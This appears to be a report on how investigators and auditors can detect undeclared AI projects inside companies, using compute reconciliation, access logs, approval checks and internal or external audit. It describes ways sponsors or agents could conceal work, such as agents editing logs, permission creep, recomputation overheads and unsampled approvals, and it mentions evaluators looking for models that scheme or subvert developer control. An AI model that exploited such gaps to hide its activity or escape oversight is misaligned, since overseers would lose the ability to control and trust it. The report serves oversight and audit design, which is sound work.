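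The four model vendors examined in *Beyond Training* (2026) already produce a usage record for every request. Anthropic's record counts the tokens (fragments of text) in the model's input and output, including its reasoning, and Amazon's cloud service adds its own billing data. If a team runs its agent on a rented model, the seller therefore has a record of that use. A developer that runs its own model on its own chips has no seller to keep these records, so it has to log internal requests itself in the same detail.

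The table describes a typical large company. An investigator should test each answer in the last column, because a senior sponsor may hold permissions that nobody remembers granting.

| Trace | Who usually keeps the record | Could the project's sponsor alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The infrastructure team, in the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips | Seldom the hours, but often the project label on each job |
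| Cloud invoices | The supplier and the finance department | Not the supplier's copy, though the sponsor may choose which budget pays |
| Model files | Storage administrators | The names of the team's own files, but not the storage logs |
| Access permissions | The security team | Sometimes the permissions, if the sponsor approves the team's requests, but not the history of changes |
| Network use | The network or security team | Not normally |
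| Staff time | Managers and the personnel department | Yes, because managers write the job descriptions and approve the timesheets |
| Data purchases | Procurement staff and the seller | The stated reason for buying, but not the payment or the seller's contract |

In most rows, the sponsor controls how an activity is described but someone else controls the measurement, so an investigator can use the measurement as evidence to check the sponsor's description. Staff time is the exception because the sponsor may control both. Staff-time records are therefore more useful for deciding who to interview than for proving that a project exists.

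### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can request, approve, carry out and record it alone. Companies commonly apply it to payments, so that the employee who picks a supplier does not also approve the invoice and send the money. In an AI company, a project's sponsor would request chips and somebody outside the sponsor's team would approve the request. The infrastructure team would then assign the chips and log their use, and the finance department would pay. Someone with none of these jobs would compare the records.

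A sponsor who wanted to conceal a project would then have to deceive or recruit several people, any of whom might refuse. Collusion can still defeat the arrangement. Volkswagen's engine development and quality departments were separate, yet supervisors in both told engineers to destroy the same document. A chief executive is harder to guard against, because the heads of infrastructure, security and finance may all report to him. The person who compares the records should therefore report to the board, as internal auditors normally do.

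AI agents can hold permissions too. Stix and colleagues count AI systems, alongside employees, among those that may have privileged access to an internal model. An agent that can both launch training runs and edit their logs combines two duties in one account. If the agent belongs to the project under investigation, the sponsor can use it to alter records that the table treats as safe. An investigator should list agents' accounts with employees' and check which records each account can change.

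### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Separate records are of little use if the investigator receives them through the people under investigation. Wirecard, a German payments company, said it kept up to €1 billion at OCBC Bank in Singapore, in accounts that a trustee managed. From 2016 to 2018 its auditor, EY, did not check this with the bank, according to people with first-hand knowledge quoted in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. A senior auditor at another firm compared asking the bank to "day-one training at audit school". EY instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself.

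Wirecard told its auditors that €1.9 billion had moved to the Philippines in late 2019. In June 2020 the banks there told EY that the paperwork was spurious and the accounts did not exist. Wirecard admitted that the money had probably never been there and filed for insolvency. Fortune (2020) reported that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account with the bank.

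The trustee's confirmations were false. Between March 2016 and April 2018, R. Shanmugaratnam, a director of the firm Citadelle, issued 13 letters stating that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion in escrow for Wirecard, according to Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). In January 2026 a Singapore court sentenced him to 10 years in prison and James O'Sullivan, who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half. Both men said they would appeal. The trial in Munich of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, began in December 2022 and still had no verdict in April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026). Braun denies wrongdoing and says he was a victim of the fraud.

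EY might have caught the problem much earlier. It wrote to Citadelle in February and March 2016 asking for confirmation, and the trustee made a statement that Wirecard's managers struggled to explain, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). The trustee then confirmed that he did hold the cash, and EY accepted this even though his word was already in doubt.

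EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee, and that even the most robust audit might miss such an elaborate fraud. That may be true of some frauds, but this one depended on nobody asking the bank. If the law did prevent EY from asking, EY could have declined to treat the cash as confirmed. Germany's audit watchdog later fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from new audits of public-interest companies for two years, as RTÉ reported in *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal*.

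Hansrudi Lenz, a professor of accounting, told the Financial Times that the auditor must have full control over the delivery of a confirmation. The current American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), has a section on keeping that control. According to the Federal Register notice (2023), it also requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or to get reliable evidence by looking directly at the outside record.

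The same rule applies to compute. A cloud supplier should send its usage statement straight to the investigator, who should find the supplier's contact details independently. A spreadsheet or screenshot that the project team forwards is about as reliable as the trustee's letters. If the company rents its chips through a reseller, the investigator should also check with the cloud provider, because a reseller is an intermediary, as the trustee was.

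When a developer owns its data centre, no outside company holds an independent record of how much compute it has used. An investigator can still take the logs directly from the system through a read-only account and compare the totals with electricity bills and chip deliveries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a more precise check that uses sensors outside the chips to help estimate how much work the chips have done.

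### Reconciling use with declarations

Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same thing and explaining every difference. Researchers studying how countries could verify AI treaties have developed a form of it called "compute accounting". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which a data centre's operator adds up its declared and verified uses and compares the total with the most computation its chips could have done. If too little capacity is left over for a forbidden training run, no such run took place there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above some size.

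Treaty inspectors may have to work from sensors and cryptographic proofs, because the inspected country won't open its systems to them. An investigator inside a company can read the logs and question the staff, so a simpler procedure will do:

1. List everywhere the company can run AI work, including rented clusters and partners' data centres. The finance department's contracts and payments are a good check on the list. A perfect match shows nothing about a cluster that is missing from it.
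2. Get the chip-hours used at each site, job by job, from the infrastructure team or the supplier.
3. Get the declared hours from the project register, the company's list of AI projects with their owners, purposes, permissions and approvals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends itemised reports that give the purpose of each activity, the calculation behind its figure and the reasons for any estimate. An entry that reads "research, 5 million hours" gives an investigator almost nothing to check.
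4. Match each job to a register entry by account, model and date. If the investigator compares only totals, a project that declares more hours than it uses can cover for one that declares none.
5. Explain the remainder, using evidence from someone other than the project's owner.
6. By a fixed date, pass whatever is still unexplained to someone with no stake in it, and copy the logs before asking the team any questions. Volkswagen's employees deleted thousands of documents once they knew that a preservation order was coming.

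A matching entry can still be false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running part of the declared work. The investigator repeats a short stretch of a training run from a saved stage, using similar chips, and checks whether the result and the time taken match the records. This can show that the declared job happened and roughly how much compute it used, but not whether the resulting model serves its declared purpose.

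### A month on 100,000 chips

Suppose a company has a single cluster of 100,000 chips, which supplies 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. The investigator's account for the month might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total supply | 72.0 |
| Idle or under repair, according to the infrastructure team | −6.0 |
| Used | 66.0 |
| Matched to the project register | −61.0 |
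| First remainder | 5.0 |
| Jobs that crashed and restarted without a project label | −1.8 |
| Safety tests logged under an old project name | −1.1 |
| Declared projects that overran, with logs to show it | −0.6 |
| Still unexplained | 1.5 |

The first time a company does this, most of the remainder is likely to come from untidy bookkeeping. The idle hours also need checking, because a chip marked as idle may be working. Power readings for that part of the cluster would show whether it is.

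To judge whether the 1.5 million unexplained chip-hours matter, the investigator converts them into operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the unexplained hours come to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is around 2% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Californian and New York laws begin to apply. A full run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours, which is 96% of the month's supply or 8% of a year's.

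Nobody could fit the full run into this month unnoticed, because it would displace nearly everything else the company does. Spread evenly over a year, though, it would take about 5.8 million hours a month, and an investigator who ignored monthly gaps below 10% would miss it entirely. Investigators should therefore carry unexplained hours over from one month to the next, so that small gaps add up to a visible total.

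A fixed percentage tolerance leaves more computing unexplained as a company grows. With a million chips instead of 100,000, the same run would take 0.8% of a year's supply. If that company left 2% unexplained, it would be overlooking about 175 million chip-hours, enough for two such runs. The tolerance should be a fixed number of operations, based on the smallest project that the board would want to know about. The company would have to recalculate that limit in chip-hours whenever it bought faster chips.

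Technical overheads can hide as much computation as careless percentages. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, which is called recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The explanation may be honest, but the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations are more than twice the unexplained amount in the example, so an investigator who accepted "recomputation" without evidence could miss a project larger than the one under suspicion. Investigators can check the run's settings to see whether the team used recomputation, and repeat a short stretch of the run to measure how much time it added.

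### Where access records matter more

The unexplained 1.5 million hours equal about 2,100 chips running all month. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it may be enough to turn an existing model into an agent through further training.

The same hours could also keep a large number of agents at work. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to write one token. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough for about 10¹³ tokens. If reading documents and inefficiency use up nine-tenths of that, a trillion tokens of writing remain. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces about 130 million in a month, so the hours would support more than 7,000 agents for a month. The assumptions are rough, but even a tenth as many agents would be a serious undeclared project.

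A team can adapt an approved model without any training by giving it new instructions and tools and letting it act without asking anyone. The chip-hours may hardly change and will match a project the company has already approved. The agent's access does change, so permissions and access logs are better evidence of this kind of concealment than compute.

Stix and colleagues recommend internal usage policies that set out who may use the most advanced internal systems and under what conditions, with levels of access based on need. An investigator can compare the actual permissions with the list approved under such a policy. Without a policy, the investigator can find out who has access but can't judge whether they should have it.

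Suppose the register shows a model approved for 20 employees, who use it to edit code, but the access log shows 26 accounts. Six of them belong to a team with no registered project. On 3 March, one of those six, an agent's account, gained permission to launch training runs. These accounts are a better lead than the unexplained hours because they come with names and a date. If the unexplained hours also began in early March, the investigator can look for jobs that the agent's account started.

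An account with more access than its owner needs may have an innocent explanation. People change jobs and keep their old permissions, so most large companies will find such accounts. An investigator should look first at permissions that someone has used, especially permission to copy a model's files, change its training or connect it to systems outside the company. It also helps to check new model files against the register. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a complete second copy is hard to overlook. But some training methods save only a small file of changes, which a search for large files would miss, so the investigator also needs the log of who loaded the original model.

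Reconciling chip-hours is therefore better at detecting large covert training than covert adaptation, though shifts in the totals can still help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests comparing the compute a company spends on running models internally with what it spends on serving customers. If the internal share rises sharply and the register lists no new projects, the investigator has a reason to examine the permissions of the agents already in use.

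### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote a fifth of the computing capacity it had already secured to this work over four years. Less than a year later both leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

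Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune) that the team never received anything close to 20%. They said that it drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that senior staff routinely refused the team's requests for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

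In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators then asked OpenAI about the pledge, including what percentage of its computing resources it was dedicating to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the commitment, which had always covered safety work across the whole company over several years, rather than one team. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But its reply on this point didn't include a figure for how much compute any team had received.

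Staff could not have settled the argument themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours by July 2023 and so had promised 20 million over four years. A team that received 1 million in the first year would be 4 million behind on an even schedule but could be on time on a back-loaded one. To check whether OpenAI was on schedule, the team would have needed an agreed timetable, the company's total in July 2023 and a record of the hours that every safety team had used.

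The dispute is about a broken or badly worded promise, and the team was not secret. It is relevant here because people inside a company can know exactly how much compute they use and still be unable to check a statement about the company as a whole. An employee who suspects an undeclared project is in much the same position. Only someone who can see both the company's total compute and the individual allocations can work out whether any is unaccounted for.

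Kahn's account also shows that approval records are a place to look for those allocations. A company with quarterly compute budgets and a procedure for extra requests should have a written decision for every large block of chips. An undeclared project would need a budget line or a series of extra grants that somebody had approved. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, then OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals and that other executives, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. Nothing suggests that either of them concealed a project, but where a few senior people decide who gets chips, one of them could approve a project and also control how the budget describes it. An investigator should therefore compare the budget with the infrastructure team's logs even when all the approvals look complete.

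### Cost, privacy and security

The cost is mostly labour, because the company already collects the measurements. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate audits of access controls, logging and similar systems as moderately expensive. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work, and these controls change more slowly than the models do. More frequent audits catch problems sooner but take more staff time. Reconciling chip-hours monthly seems reasonable, since even a fast covert training run would take weeks. Changes to an agent's permissions need checking within days, because an agent can do a lot in a month.

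Companies should not expect their financial auditors to do this job. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the unexplained hours in the example would cost $3 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue could leave that amount unexplained and still have fair accounts, so a financial auditor would have little reason to pursue it. The board has reason to pursue it anyway, because it needs to know what the chips were doing.

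Staff can fairly object that access logs can show when they work, what they read and whom they work with. A manager could use the logs to judge performance or to find out who has been talking to a regulator. To limit the intrusion, an investigator can start with totals for each project and open an individual's log only to explain a specific gap. The company should record these searches and bar managers from using the results for anything else. Strict rules also help the investigator, because employees who think the logs are used to spy on them will do more of their work outside the logged systems.

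The security objection is stronger. A thief who obtained a central list of every internal model, with its capabilities, location and users, would know what to steal and whose account to use. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that giving auditors technical information improves their work but increases this risk. Their options for managing it include tiered access, a closed environment for viewing sensitive material, and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can retrieve data.

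A register used for reconciliation can list each project's code name, owner, approvals, permissions and chip-hours without describing how the model works or where its files are. The most sensitive entries can sit in a separate section that only the board's auditor and a few cleared staff can open, as long as their hours still count towards the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes receipts that would prove facts about a workload without revealing its contents. These would be most useful to an outside regulator. Companies can reconcile their own records without waiting for them.

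Some risk would remain, since even a list of code names and chip-hours shows which projects matter most. But keeping no list is also a security risk, because a company's security staff cannot protect a model they don't know exists.

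## Checking whether declared purposes and safety approvals are true

A project can differ from its entry on the register even when every chip-hour is accounted for. The claims most worth checking are what the project is for and whether anyone approved it. The project's owner usually makes both claims, but an investigator can check them against records kept by other people.

### Why a label proves little

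A "coding assistant" can be a simple aid or an autonomous agent built on the same model, depending on its tools, permissions, running time, memory and ability to start other agents. A company can turn one into the other without changing the model's files, so a reviewer who tests only the model will get the same results before and after.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe configuration drift, in which even a modest change, such as enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter, may alter what a system can do. They list it among the ways an auditor's findings can be accurate for the part examined but not for the whole company. An auditor may also pick the best-behaved of a company's many systems, or assume that components that are safe separately will stay safe when connected. Honest companies cause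 these errors by accident, but the errors also benefit an owner with something to hide.

Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could judge a system by what it does, whatever its developer calls it. Regulators would ask whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. As Kwon and Casper concede, a regulator would have to take the company's word for the answers, but an investigator inside the company can look them up.

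### Comparing the purpose with the configuration

The first two columns of this table are a checklist for any agent project. The other two apply it to an invented case, in which a safety committee approved a "coding assistant" on 12 January and an auditor examined it on 1 September.

| Feature | Where to find the actual setting | Approved in January | Running in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The running system's configuration and its log of tool use | Reads code and suggests edits | Also runs commands and launches training jobs |
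| Permissions | The security team's access records | Read-only access to one code repository | Write access to 14 repositories and the training cluster |
| Human approval | The approval settings and the log of decisions | An engineer accepts each edit | A person approves only releases to customers |
| Running time | Logs of the software that schedules jobs | 10 minutes a session | No limit; the longest run lasted six days |
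| Memory | The storage attached to the agent's account | None between sessions | Notes and plans from earlier runs |
| Other agents | Records of which account started each process | Cannot start any | Each agent can start up to 40 |
| Standing instructions | Their version history, including who edited them | Answer engineers' questions | Pursue research goals that staff set weekly |
| Safeguards | Settings of the filters and monitors | Standard refusals; full monitoring | A model that refuses nothing; no monitoring of the agents it starts |
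| Users | The access log | 30 engineers | 12 researchers |

The project's use of agents has grown even though it has fewer users. In January, 30 engineers each ran about 20 ten-minute sessions a day, or 100 agent-hours in total. In September, each of the 12 researchers had one agent running around the clock, and each agent could run 40 others. That allowed up to 12 × 41 × 24 ≈ 11,800 agent-hours a day, nearly 120 times the January total.

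Most rows have an innocent explanation on their own. A coding assistant may need to run commands to test its edits, and a long job may need memory. The combination is harder to explain, because an agent that can launch training jobs, remember the results and recruit help can carry out a research project over several weeks. The auditor should ask the owner what work the September system does that the January one could not. If the owner says it trains models, the declared purpose is no longer true, even if the agent still suggests edits.

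The auditor should check whether the agent has used each permission or only holds it. If the agent is allowed to launch training jobs but has never done so, the owner's description may still be accurate, and the fault lies with whoever granted more access than the work required. The auditor should also take the settings from the system that staff use, since a design document or demonstration copy may differ from it.

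The next step is to date each change and find out who asked for it. In this case the security team granted command-line access in March and write access in April, and the infrastructure team opened the training cluster in June. Each team received a reasonable request from an approved project. Nobody compared the combined requests with what the committee had approved, so up to this point the evidence suggests neglect.

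In a message on 20 June, the owner asked for capacity for "overnight training experiments". In another on 1 July, the owner confirmed the register entry, which still read "suggests code edits to engineers". The owner is unlikely to have forgotten the first message within eleven days, so the two messages are better evidence of concealment than any of the permissions. The auditor should still ask who filled in the July form, because an assistant may have renewed a page of entries without reading them.

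### Verifying an approval

An approval is a claim about what somebody else decided, so the person to ask is whoever supposedly decided it, as Mira Murati did over GPT-4 Turbo. An auditor can verify one in six steps:

1. Get the record directly from the approver, along with any related requests that the approver refused or postponed. A project team could forward one genuine approval and leave out two refusals.
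2. Check that the approver had the authority to give it and did not work for the project's sponsor.
3. Check that it covers this version of the model. The approver can record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor recalculates the code from the model in use and compares the two.
4. Check that it covers this use, with these tools, permissions and users. A hash of the model's files cannot show this, so the approved configuration needs a hash of its own.
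5. Read what the approver was given to read. A committee can sincerely approve a project on the strength of a false description, and its signature will be perfectly genuine.
6. Check the dates and conditions. The approval should come before the use it covers, and someone should be able to show that the team met any conditions attached to it.

Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures for cases where an auditor can use a model but not open its files. These compare patterns in a model's outputs to test whether the model in service is the one that was audited.

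Dates need particular care when checking approvals for internal use. In a survey of five developers published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one company said external safety testing had finished only after broad internal deployment, while another said it had finished before. Late testing does not necessarily break any rule, but test results dated just before a public release do not show that anyone approved the preceding months of internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

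In the invented case, the committee confirms that it approved the coding assistant on 12 January. The approval passes the first two steps but fails the next two, because the committee approved an earlier model with read-only access. The owner can truthfully tell a director that "the safety committee approved this project", and the director will form a false belief about the system now running.

Companies can prevent this by deciding in advance which changes end an approval. A reasonable list would include:

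- a different model, or further training of the same one
- any new tool that can change something outside the conversation
- write access to another system
- the removal of a human approval step, a filter or a monitor
- memory between sessions, or the ability to start other agents
- a doubling of the agent's running time or computation since the last approval.

California already requires large developers to publish their criteria for when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need new disclosures, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. An auditor may therefore find that the company has already written part of such a list, and can check the company against it. Kwon and Casper also discuss limits on the total computation a system uses while running. Such limits are harder to game than a judgement about purpose, but they track risk less directly.

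The list will work better if the access system enforces it. If the security team's software grants write access only with the number of an approval that covers it, the owner has to go back to the committee before the agent changes. Without this check, the auditor learns about the change months later. The software needs an emergency override, and the auditor should review every use of it.

### What a sample can find

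A large company may have too many approvals to check this thoroughly. Suppose it has 200, of which 10 are false, and an auditor picks 41 at random. The chance that all ten are among the 159 left unchecked is (159 × 158 × … × 150) ÷ (200 × 199 × … × 191), or about 9.5%, so the sample contains at least one false approval about 90% of the time. The chance of including a false approval falls quickly when there are fewer of them.

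| False approvals among 200 | Approximate chance that a random sample of 41 contains one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false approval they check. If checks catch only four in five false approvals, the 90% figure drops to about 84%.

Random sampling is therefore good at detecting routine misuse of approvals. If teams often reuse old approvals for new systems that those approvals don't cover, the auditor will probably find an example, which is a reason to check the rest. If ten or more approvals (at least one in twenty) were false, a sample would contain none of them less than 10% of the time, so an auditor who finds none can be fairly confident that fewer than one in twenty are false.

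Random sampling is a poor way to find a single hidden project, because the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200 approvals to have a 90% chance of finding it. Sampling 41 approvals each quarter gives an 82% chance over a year if the auditor skips those already checked, but only 60% if each sample is drawn from all 200. Skipping an approval is safe only if the system has not changed since the last check, however, and the fastest-changing projects most need rechecking.

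Choosing some approvals because they look risky works better. Warning signs include permissions that have grown greatly since the approval, an approver who reports to the sponsor, an unusually fast decision, and a sponsor senior enough to influence the people who would object. Suppose the auditor ranks all 200 approvals on such signs, with a 70% chance that the one false approval lands in the top 20. Checking those 20 and a random 21 of the other 180 finds it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 21/180, or about 74%. The same number of checks, 41, gave about 20% before. The 70% is a guess, but even at 40% the total is 47%. The random checks are worth keeping because staff may learn which signs the auditor looks for.

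Neither method can find an unregistered project, because the auditor draws both samples from the register. Finding one requires comparing the register with records kept elsewhere, such as chip-hour records and access logs.

### Internal audit

Safety reviewers should not be the only people checking approvals, since they would be checking their own work. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for giving the job to internal auditors. Usually, the teams that build products are responsible for the risks they create, and specialists in risk, law and security advise and challenge them. Internal auditors test whether this arrangement works. They belong to the company but are independent of senior management and report to the board, normally through its audit committee.

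Most directors work part-time and need a source other than the executives to judge what executives tell them. In Schuett's description, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. Internal auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such frameworks may require a pause when safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett proposes that the auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether people are treating the framework as a formality.

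Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of such a function into the models themselves, the systems around them (access controls, logs and monitoring) and the company's decision-making. Auditors checking a declared purpose mostly need to examine the surrounding systems, while those checking an approval need to examine how the decision was made. Examining only the decision-making is risky. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

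The auditors can be employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Employees know the systems and can examine sensitive material on site, but outsiders may suspect them of being lenient on their own company. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, though it may not notice when staff work differently from what the documents describe. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. A young company can build up to this in stages. The British bank Monzo, for example, moved from fully outsourced auditors in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024. For a project sponsored by the chief executive, I would want outsiders involved from the start, because employees have more to lose by reporting what they find.

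High-risk areas are usually audited once a year. Gomez and colleagues note that frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would catch about one release in three. They suggest annual reviews for decision-making, which changes slowly, and more frequent or automated checks for systems. A focused review after an unexpected event can take six to eight weeks. To check declared purposes, a program could compare each agent's settings with the approved ones every night, and auditors could sample the approvals quarterly.

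Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to whatever they need, which worries companies whose model weights are worth stealing. But an auditor can complete almost all of the purpose checklist without the weights, by checking permissions, logs and settings and conducting interviews. The information this involves is sensitive, but it would not let a thief run the model.

No leading AI company is clearly known to have an internal audit function for safety. In 2024 Schuett found that no frontier developer seemed to have one, but warned that some might have such a team under another name or without publicising it. At the end of 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide controls or compliance with the safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found at least two developers' safety frameworks that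 mentioned neither internal nor external audit.

Google and Meta very probably have internal auditors for their finances, since both belong to listed groups, where internal audit is standard, but those auditors may not examine AI agents. Anthropic has had a team to demonstrate how its methods for controlling models could fail, which is different from reporting to directors on whether managers describe their projects truthfully.

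*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to each form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the external auditors to finish. A monitoring team that reports to the executives whose projects it monitors is not an internal audit function, so the first thing to ask about each new team is who can dismiss its head.

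### What outside auditors could detect

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for outside audits, based on how much the auditor must take on trust. Their estimates of the costs are rough.

| Level | Length and access | Could detect | Would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; one system and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
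| 2, moderate | Months; internal records, samples of logs, compute allocations and interviews | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs, "shadow" systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
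| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, though both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. So the audits that companies can buy today rely on the company not actively deceiving the auditor, which is acceptable when looking for careless mistakes but makes them useless for finding a hidden project.

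A level 2 audit could expose a misdescribed project, because an auditor with access records, compute allocations and staff to interview can work through the checklist for any project in the sample. It is difficult to get the right project into the sample, so outside auditors should choose the projects themselves from the full register.

### What auditors have been allowed to see

Actual access has mostly been much narrower. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. There were exceptions. OpenAI gave Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models so it could look for scheming. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, relying mainly on Anthropic's written answers, interviews and a checklist, and judged where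 the evidence was strong or weak. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site.

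NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it fell short of the pledge but welcomed it because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

In the two pilots, Apollo is looking for models that try to subvert their developers' control, and Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Neither organisation has been engaged to check OpenAI's list of projects against what is running, although Apollo's plan includes internal deployment, so its staff could come across a system that does not match its description.

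### Access, expertise and delay

In a company dominated by its founders, auditors may receive very little information despite having an impressive title. A dispute between OpenAI and Apollo shows how this could happen even with a signed agreement. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that, less than three weeks after Apollo announced its pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said that discussions were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, a safety group, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

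Chen's reply does not rule out wider access later, and a company can reasonably begin with a small part of its work. The public knows about the disagreement because Apollo had kept the right to describe its limits. Other auditors may not have that freedom. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that both companies had tried to control what outside auditors publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Protecting secrets can justify removing a technical detail from a public report, but not the statement that the auditor asked for a record and did not get it.

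Boards can borrow a rule from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference and reflect it in the conclusion. A refusal then counts against the company, because the directors receive "we could not verify this approval" as a finding. The board should also set the auditors' access, budget and pay itself, because Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. These measures don't help much if the founders also control the board. In that case, only a regulator with the power to demand records could insist on access. Schuett expects regulation to be necessary eventually, on the more general ground that nobody should rely on developers to set up internal audit voluntarily.

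The complaint that auditors lack the expertise is partly right. Schuett found few people who knew both AI and internal auditing, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. These are serious problems when establishing whether a model is dangerous, but much smaller ones when checking a register. An IT auditor doesn't need to be able to build a model to see that an agent with read-only approval has write access, or that a committee approved a different version. Companies can pair such auditors with AI specialists for harder judgements, such as whether a new tool changes what the agent can do.

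Reviews do slow research. Schuett thinks it plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. But Schuett adds that rushed releases are expensive too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument is weaker for an internal agent, because investors will not see its mistakes.

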